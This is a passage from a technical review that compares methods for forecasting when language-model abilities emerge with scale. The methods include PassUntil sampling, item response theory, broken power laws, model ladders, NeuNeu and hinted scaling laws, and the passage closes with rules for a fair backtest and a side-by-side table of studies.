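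A researcher could use the Pythia data to test how much the tail helps, by estimating the smaller models' success rates on each of the 128 problems, extrapolating them and comparing the forecasts with the 12-billion-parameter model's results. The exponents in the table can't replace this test, because they describe the whole set of problems and don't show whether each problem keeps its place in the order of difficulty. Lucky guesses would also make some problems look closer to being solved than they are.

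### PassUntil: sampling until a success

Hu and colleagues linked rare successes to larger models using a method they call PassUntil, which samples each question until r answers are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They set r as low as 1 or 2 to save computation.

Such small values make the estimate for a single question very noisy. For rare successes, one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 3.6 with r = 1 and 2.2 with r = 2. When a researcher compares two models on one question with r = 2, the error in the ratio of their pass rates is typically a factor of about three, so a real threefold improvement could easily go undetected.

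Averaging r/K over many questions reduces the noise but leaves a bias. With r = 1 and a true pass rate of 0.001, the average of 1/K is about 0.0069, almost seven times the true rate. At a true rate of 0.1, it is about 0.26, or 2.6 times the true rate. A real 100-fold improvement would therefore look like a 37-fold one. When r is at least 2, the estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased. Averaging the logarithms of r/K also mostly avoids the problem when successes are rare, because the bias is then nearly constant and cancels in comparisons between models.

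Hu and colleagues combined these measurements with scaling curves for individual questions. Before training a 2.4-billion-parameter model, they forecast how well it would write code, and they report a deviation of 0.05%. The result is impressive, but the model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the 1.5-billion-parameter model in their series. They forecast a score after a small increase in model size and did not forecast the compute at which an ability would appear.

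Hu and colleagues tentatively attribute the accelerated emergence on some of their artificial pattern-learning tasks to a second mechanism inside the model, but averaging over questions that improve at different rates could produce the same acceleration. Suppose one question's pass rate starts at 0.001 and doubles with each increase in model size, while another's starts at 0.00001 and rises tenfold each time. Their average pass rate grows by factors of 2.1, 2.4 and 3.6 over three increases, although each question's own growth factor stays constant. To support a second mechanism, researchers would have to find acceleration on single questions or show that the questions in each task improve at similar rates.

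PassUntil also uses most of its samples on the hardest questions. On the Beta benchmark with r = 1, it makes an average of about 56 attempts per question when the limit is 1,000. Raising the limit to 100,000 reduces the share of questions without a success from 2.8% to 0.28% but increases the average to about 560 attempts. With no limit, the average would be infinite.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show in *More Bang for the Buck* that this happens whenever the exponent is below 1, which is the common case. If a model works on each problem until it succeeds, the number of problems solved grows only as a power of the total number of attempts. With an exponent of 0.35, ten times as many attempts solve about 2.2 times as many problems. Their alternative is to give every unsolved problem one attempt, remove those the model solves, and repeat. They prove that this method solves more problems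 on average for a given budget, and they tested it on HumanEval, GSM8K, 500 MMLU-Pro questions and SWE-bench Lite.

The share of problems still unsolved after k rounds also estimates the failure rate at k, so measuring the exponent takes less compute. But the method stops at the first success, so it gives the same noisy estimate for each question as PassUntil with r = 1. Like Brown's and Levi's work, it measures the effect of more samples on an existing model, while Hu and colleagues forecast the performance of a larger one.

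The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes another approach for questions that a model never answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure performance on simpler proxy tasks that correlates with the ability of interest. They found that emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. This approach avoids having to detect rare successes, but it requires choosing a proxy that will still correlate with the target ability in larger models.

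### Item response theory for repeated attempts

Truong and colleagues used item response theory to estimate pass@k from a small number of samples. They replace the measured success rate on each question with the rate p that the one-parameter formula predicts:

average pass@k = mean over all questions of 1 − (1 − p)^k

Because the question difficulties come from other models, a question that the new model has never solved can still have a predicted success rate above zero.

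The researchers collected up to 2,500 answers from each of 12 models on 120 questions. The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, MMLU-Pro and Global MMLU Lite, a multilingual version of MMLU. In each of 100 random splits, they estimated question difficulties from eight models and took 50 samples per question from each of the other four. They then compared an item response forecast of −ln(pass@k) with one that used the measured success rates directly. The item response forecast had a lower mean error for nearly all combinations of model and benchmark.

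The baseline was at a disadvantage on hard questions. A model with a success rate of 1% has a 61% chance of failing all 50 attempts. If it does, the baseline predicts that it will never succeed, although it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,500 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues' distribution-based estimator is designed for this problem and would be a fairer comparison, but Truong and colleagues didn't include it.

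Truong and colleagues also predicted results on harder questions from ability measured on easier ones, and results on AIME 2025 from AIME 2024. The forecasts were close to the measured curves in the examples they plot. Abilities on the two competitions had a correlation of 0.80, lower than for the two ARC benchmarks in their training-compute experiment. They call the evidence preliminary because it covers few models and questions. Nine of the 12 models are Qwen models or were built from them, so the question difficulties may not carry over as well to an unrelated family.

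Xu and colleagues removed the hardest questions before clustering. Truong and colleagues also removed questions with extremely low success rates, because those questions did little to distinguish between the models. Removing them changes the pass@k curve that the method has to predict. In the Beta benchmark, dropping every question with a success rate below 1 in 1,000 would remove only 3% of the questions, but it would reduce the failure rate after 10,000 attempts from 0.9% to less than 1 in 10 million. The power law would also disappear, so Truong and colleagues' results don't show whether item response theory can predict the tail.

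## How do item-level methods compare with aggregate fits in fair tests?

Researchers have tested item-level methods on different benchmarks, with different models and against different baselines, so the published errors don't show which method is best. Some of the strongest recent forecasts also come from methods that don't sort questions by difficulty. A fair comparison would put all of these methods through the same backtest, in which each uses only data from smaller models to forecast the results of larger models that already exist.

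### Rules for a fair backtest

To find out whether individual questions help to predict when accuracy will rise, researchers would need to:

1. Choose the cut-offs in training compute by a fixed rule, such as one at every doubling, without looking at where accuracy rises.
2. Use only models below the cut-off to group the questions or estimate their difficulty.
3. Give both methods the same models, the same sampled answers and the same kind of score. If one method gets an extra model at the target's scale, the other should get it too.
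4. Measure the error in accuracy and also the error in log compute at the emergence threshold.
5. Include tasks on which accuracy stays flat, and count the false alarms.
6. Forecast several target models, from more than one family.
7. State the uncertainty of each forecast before checking it.

The fourth rule is to report errors in both accuracy and timing, because the same error in accuracy can correspond to very different errors in timing. Suppose a model scores 26% and the forecast was 13%. If accuracy follows a logistic curve from 0 to 1 with a steepness of 2.6 per tenfold increase in compute, the forecast curve reaches 26% at about twice the compute the model used. With a steepness of 0.5, it reaches 26% at about 50 times that compute.

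On a flat task, the true threshold is unknown, but some forecasts can already be shown to be wrong. If the largest model was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and accuracy hasn't moved, a forecast threshold of 10²³ is too early by at least a factor of ten. Nobody can yet score a forecast of 10²⁵. The test also needs a fair number of flat tasks. A method with a 26% false alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on ten flat tasks. With 30 flat tasks, a method with a rate just under 10% would have the same chance.

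The small models must also be well tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and extrapolated to one with 268 million. They tried different combinations of hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. With four combinations per model size, they saw no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

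Small models were harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of hyperparameter combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The best of four random combinations would come that close 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one. Poor tuning makes the small models look worse, which exaggerates the improvement with scale. This experiment measured loss rather than accuracy, but badly tuned models would harm both item-level and aggregate forecasts.

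Other researchers need enough data to repeat the test. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that 19 came with analysis code and 17 with scores or checkpoints. A backtest of an item-level method also requires every model's result on every question. The survey describes forecasting new abilities at larger scales as an open question.

### Formulas that allow a sudden change

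An ordinary power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so it can't represent a curve that is flat and then drops. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several straight lines with smooth bends. For an error rate that starts at chance and has one bend, it becomes

y = a + b × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−cf)

Here x is the amount of training, a is the lowest error the model can reach, and b is the gap between a and chance. The curve bends at d, c is the slope after the bend, and a smaller f makes the bend sharper.

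The researchers compared this formula with four older ones on 20 language curves, with the amount of training data on the horizontal axis. Ten of the curves show error rates on BIG-Bench tasks, and the other ten show loss. The formula extrapolated best on 15 of the 20, including seven of the BIG-Bench curves. The researchers fitted all the formulas to the same data, which makes this a fairer comparison than most, but the fitted points usually included the region around a bend.

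Four-digit addition was a harder test. The bend came at about 415 training examples. Caballero and colleagues used a formula designed for sudden changes, but they could extrapolate accurately only when their data included results from training sets of at least 720 examples, 1.7 times as many as at the bend. Each point was an average over more than 1,000 training runs, so there was very little noise.

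Under this formula, accuracy barely rises before a sharp bend. On a four-option benchmark, guessing gives an error of 0.75. With a = 0, c = 2 and f = 0.5, accuracy reaches 40% at half the amount of training where the bend occurs. With a sharper bend (f = 0.1), accuracy at that point is 25.01%, which no realistic test could distinguish from guessing.

### Model ladders

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast the accuracy of two open OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the combined compute of the two larger models. Training the larger models took roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones.

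They used the usual two-step fit, from scale to loss and from loss to accuracy. Their first step predicts the loss on the correct answers, with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The table gives the final error as a percentage of the actual accuracy.

| Benchmark | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.7% |
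| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC Easy | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| ARC Challenge | 16.9% | 17.5% |

The forecasts missed by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger, and both were within two points on the first four benchmarks. When the researchers predicted accuracy in a single step from N and D, they missed by more than 30 points on average. An aggregate method can therefore be quite accurate or useless on the same models, depending on the quantity it extrapolates.

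A final forecast can also be accurate because errors cancel. On BoolQ, which Bhagia and colleagues left out of the main test because it was noisy, the first step missed by 11.4% and the second by 4.3%, but the two steps combined missed by only 1.8%. With only one or two target models, we can't tell whether the errors would keep canceling.

The ladder test also avoided the problem of emergence, because the researchers scored the text of each option instead of asking for a letter. They found that models can't answer by letter until they have several billion parameters. They present only preliminary forecasts for the letter format and describe accuracy on it as harder to extrapolate.

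### Small changes in the test can change the trend

Other tasks are less predictable. Lourie and colleagues reached their figure of 39% by sorting 46 tasks from an earlier study according to how accuracy changed with loss. On 18 of them, accuracy closely followed

accuracy = a × e^(c × loss) + b

with constants a, b and c fitted to each task. On the other 28, accuracy got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly. A task that follows a clean sigmoid counts as a sudden rise, not as predictable. The 39% is therefore the record of one simple formula, and a more flexible aggregate fit might do better.

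The choice of text for measuring loss reversed some comparisons. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama text collection appeared to improve faster than those trained on C4, another collection, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared to improve faster.

Performance on the same benchmark can also scale differently in two studies. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy changed direction in the earlier study's models but improved smoothly in the *DataDecide* models. The studies differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On BoolQ, the earlier study found a trend, but its models covered a wider range of losses than the *DataDecide* models. The failure of Item Response Scaling Laws on BoolQ may therefore be partly due to the narrower range of losses.

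These changes can also alter the difficulty of individual questions, so a fair backtest must use exactly the same test for the small models and the target model.

### A neural network that learns from past runs

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formula with a small neural network called NeuNeu. They trained it on 144 runs of *DataDecide* models, each tested on 66 tasks, so that it could learn the many shapes of accuracy curves. For a new run, NeuNeu predicts accuracy over the rest of training from the model's accuracy over the first 20% and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

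The test runs included new random seeds, a training text that NeuNeu hadn't seen, Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. NeuNeu's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. On MMLU, the errors were 2.0 and 3.6, while always predicting the average accuracy from the training runs gave an error of 3.9.

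The comparison gave each method an advantage. The logistic curves were given the true loss at the later checkpoint, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But each task had a single curve, which ignored how well the new model was already doing. If a run's accuracy is three points above the curve after 20% of training, NeuNeu can start its forecast from that accuracy, but the logistic curve can't. A fairer baseline would shift the curve to match the accuracy seen so far.

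A version of NeuNeu that used only past accuracy achieved about 90% of the full version's improvement over the logistic curves. The probabilities of individual tokens supplied the other 10%, and using their average instead gave no benefit over past accuracy alone. In this test, token probabilities therefore contained some useful information that is lost in their average, but it improved the forecasts much less than past accuracy did.

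NeuNeu also estimates its uncertainty. It predicts five quantiles, which are levels that the true accuracy should fall below 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the time. Hu, Pan and colleagues trained it with the pinball loss, which charges a forecast q of quantile τ

τ × (y − q) if the true value y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

The range from the 10% to the 90% quantile contained 77.6% of the true values, close to the intended 80%.

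The same loss could score forecasts of an emergence threshold in log compute. If a forecaster puts the 90% quantile at 10²⁵ FLOP, the loss would be 0.1 for a true threshold of 10²⁴ and 0.9 for one of 10²⁶. This rewards a narrow range, as long as the true threshold rarely falls outside it.

NeuNeu can help a developer decide whether to continue a training run. Given a pair of runs, it correctly predicted which would perform better at the end 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. It can't help a developer decide whether to start a run, because it needs data from the first fifth of that run. The researchers tested how well it predicts accuracy, but not how well it predicts when a rise will begin.

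### Giving small models hints

Many recent forecasts avoid the flat part of the curve. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), some fit only models that already score above chance, as in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, while others replace accuracy with a smoother score. *Hinted Scaling Laws* keeps accuracy and makes the questions easier.

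They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden at random.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, called the teacher, influence each token of the answer.

Item-level methods look for easier questions within a benchmark, whereas hints create easier versions of every question. At each level of help, accuracy generally rises with scale, and more help moves the rise to smaller models. The researchers fit one formula to all the results:

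accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and F is the floor. A and L are the upper and lower limits of the sigmoid. Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 8. Raising H from 0 to 0.5 then has the same effect as raising C by two units, or increasing compute 100-fold, so a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP scores as well with that help as one trained with 10²² FLOP does without it. To forecast an ordinary score, the researchers set H to zero.

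The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and 256 problems from GSM8K. Without hints, every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest scored 25.9%. With logit mixing, a fit to models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the largest model's score to within three percentage points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and fitting it to models up to 10²² FLOP still left the prediction 12 points too low.

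This result is impressive because the forecast started in the flat stretch and extended to a thousand times more compute. The researchers also repeated it with nine sets of small models, instead of choosing one convenient cut-off. The mean error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6. But they needed several runs at most model sizes for this accuracy. With only the original run at each size, the mean error was 10.2 points.

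They tested truncation and masking on Delphi and on four families of finished models from Qwen and Gemma, using AIME and a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The average of the two hinted forecasts beat the sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons. Across all families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 points.

Part of that gap comes from a weak baseline. The sigmoid, fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models that scored close to zero on AIME, predicted nearly 100% for the largest model, which scored 12%. It missed by 88 points, while the hinted forecast missed by 3. Predicting no change would have been a stronger baseline, missing by about 11 points, though the hinted forecast was still much better.

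Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested a two-step fit similar to a model ladder. When they used only the small Delphi models, its predictions were off by 16 to 24 points because the second step had only near-zero scores to fit. The ladders worked on models that already scored above chance.

A further comparison, closer to the item-level methods, used pass@k as a kind of hint, with more attempts counting as more help. This usually beat the sigmoid but did worse than truncation and masking together. This result doesn't rule out that pass rates on individual questions could give a better forecast.

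Making a test easier with hints is useful only if the hints separate models that score the same without them. Suppose a hint gives a model the correct answer outright with probability H. The model's new score depends only on H and its old score, so two models that both scored zero still look identical. The researchers prove that such a hint can't improve the best possible forecast.

The method requires a correct worked solution to every question. Frontier models wrote the solutions for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, but people would have to write them for an ability that no model has yet. Logit mixing also needs a teacher that is already good at the task.

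The main results leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero, on the grounds that prediction would be trivial. But these flat tasks are where a method could wrongly predict an improvement, because some questions might become solvable with a hint long before any available model can solve them alone.

The formula does imply an emergence threshold. If F lies between L and A, accuracy without hints leaves the floor at

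C = [ln((F − L) / (A − F)) − β₃] / β₁

The researchers report errors in accuracy but not in this value of C, so the test doesn't show how well hints predict timing.

### The tests side by side

| Study and method | Data used | Target | Measure | Was the threshold forecast? | Fairness conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lo, Slice-and-Sandwich | Public models below a cut-off | Larger models, mainly on three tasks | Accuracy, compared mainly by eye | No, it set the cut-off | Difficulty from models below the cut-off; same models for both fits |
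| OpenAI, difficulty buckets | Models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute | GPT-4 on HumanEval | Mean log pass rate | No | Forecast fixed in advance |
| Xu and colleagues, Clustering-On-Difficulty | Eight small models, with or without an anchor | One model on eight benchmarks | Accuracy | No | Same small models for both fits in the version without an anchor |
| Truong and colleagues, Item Response Scaling Laws | Smaller *DataDecide* models, with questions calibrated on other data mixtures | 20 data mixtures at 1 billion parameters | Ranking | No | Several targets |
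| Hu, Liu and colleagues, PassUntil | Models with up to 1.5 billion parameters | One model with 2.4 billion, writing code | Task score | No | Forecast made before training |
| Caballero and colleagues, broken power laws | Earlier points on each curve | Later points on 20 language curves | Log error | No, addition required data from past the bend | Same data for every formula; several targets |
| Bhagia and colleagues, model ladders | 16 small models | Two models on eight benchmarks | Accuracy | No, small models were already above chance | Only smaller models in the fit; more than one target |
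| Hu, Pan and colleagues, NeuNeu | 144 other runs and the first 20% of the target run | The rest of the run, on 66 tasks | Accuracy and ranking | No | Several families; stated uncertainty |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues, hints | Small models with and without hints | Larger models from five families | Accuracy | Not scored | A series of cut-offs; several families; same models as the baseline |

None of the nine studies meets all seven conditions. Their main results are errors in predicted scores or rankings, which don't show how far a predicted compute threshold was from the actual one, or how often a method predicted a rise that didn't happen.

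The error sizes also don't show which method is best, because the forecasts weren't equally hard. Its anchor helped Clustering-On-Difficulty, and NeuNeu predicted only the remaining four fifths of a run, while the hinted forecast on GSM8K covered a thousandfold increase in compute. For forecasting from a flat average, the hinted tests are stronger evidence than any of the item-level tests.

Delphi would be a good place to compare item-level and aggregate methods directly. The researchers drew 64 answers per problem without hints from each run, and most model sizes have three runs, which gives 192 answers per problem. If all 192 are wrong, the average pass rate is probably below 1.6%. This many answers is enough to rank many of the easier problems but not the hardest. A forecaster could use the same models to fit the pass rates of individual problems, the average score and the hinted scores,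 then see which fit best predicts when accuracy will pass 5%.

Even then, the answer would be imprecise. Delphi has no models between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP or between 10²² and 10²³, so the true crossing point would be uncertain by up to a factor of ten. Measuring timing errors more precisely would require training more models in those gaps.
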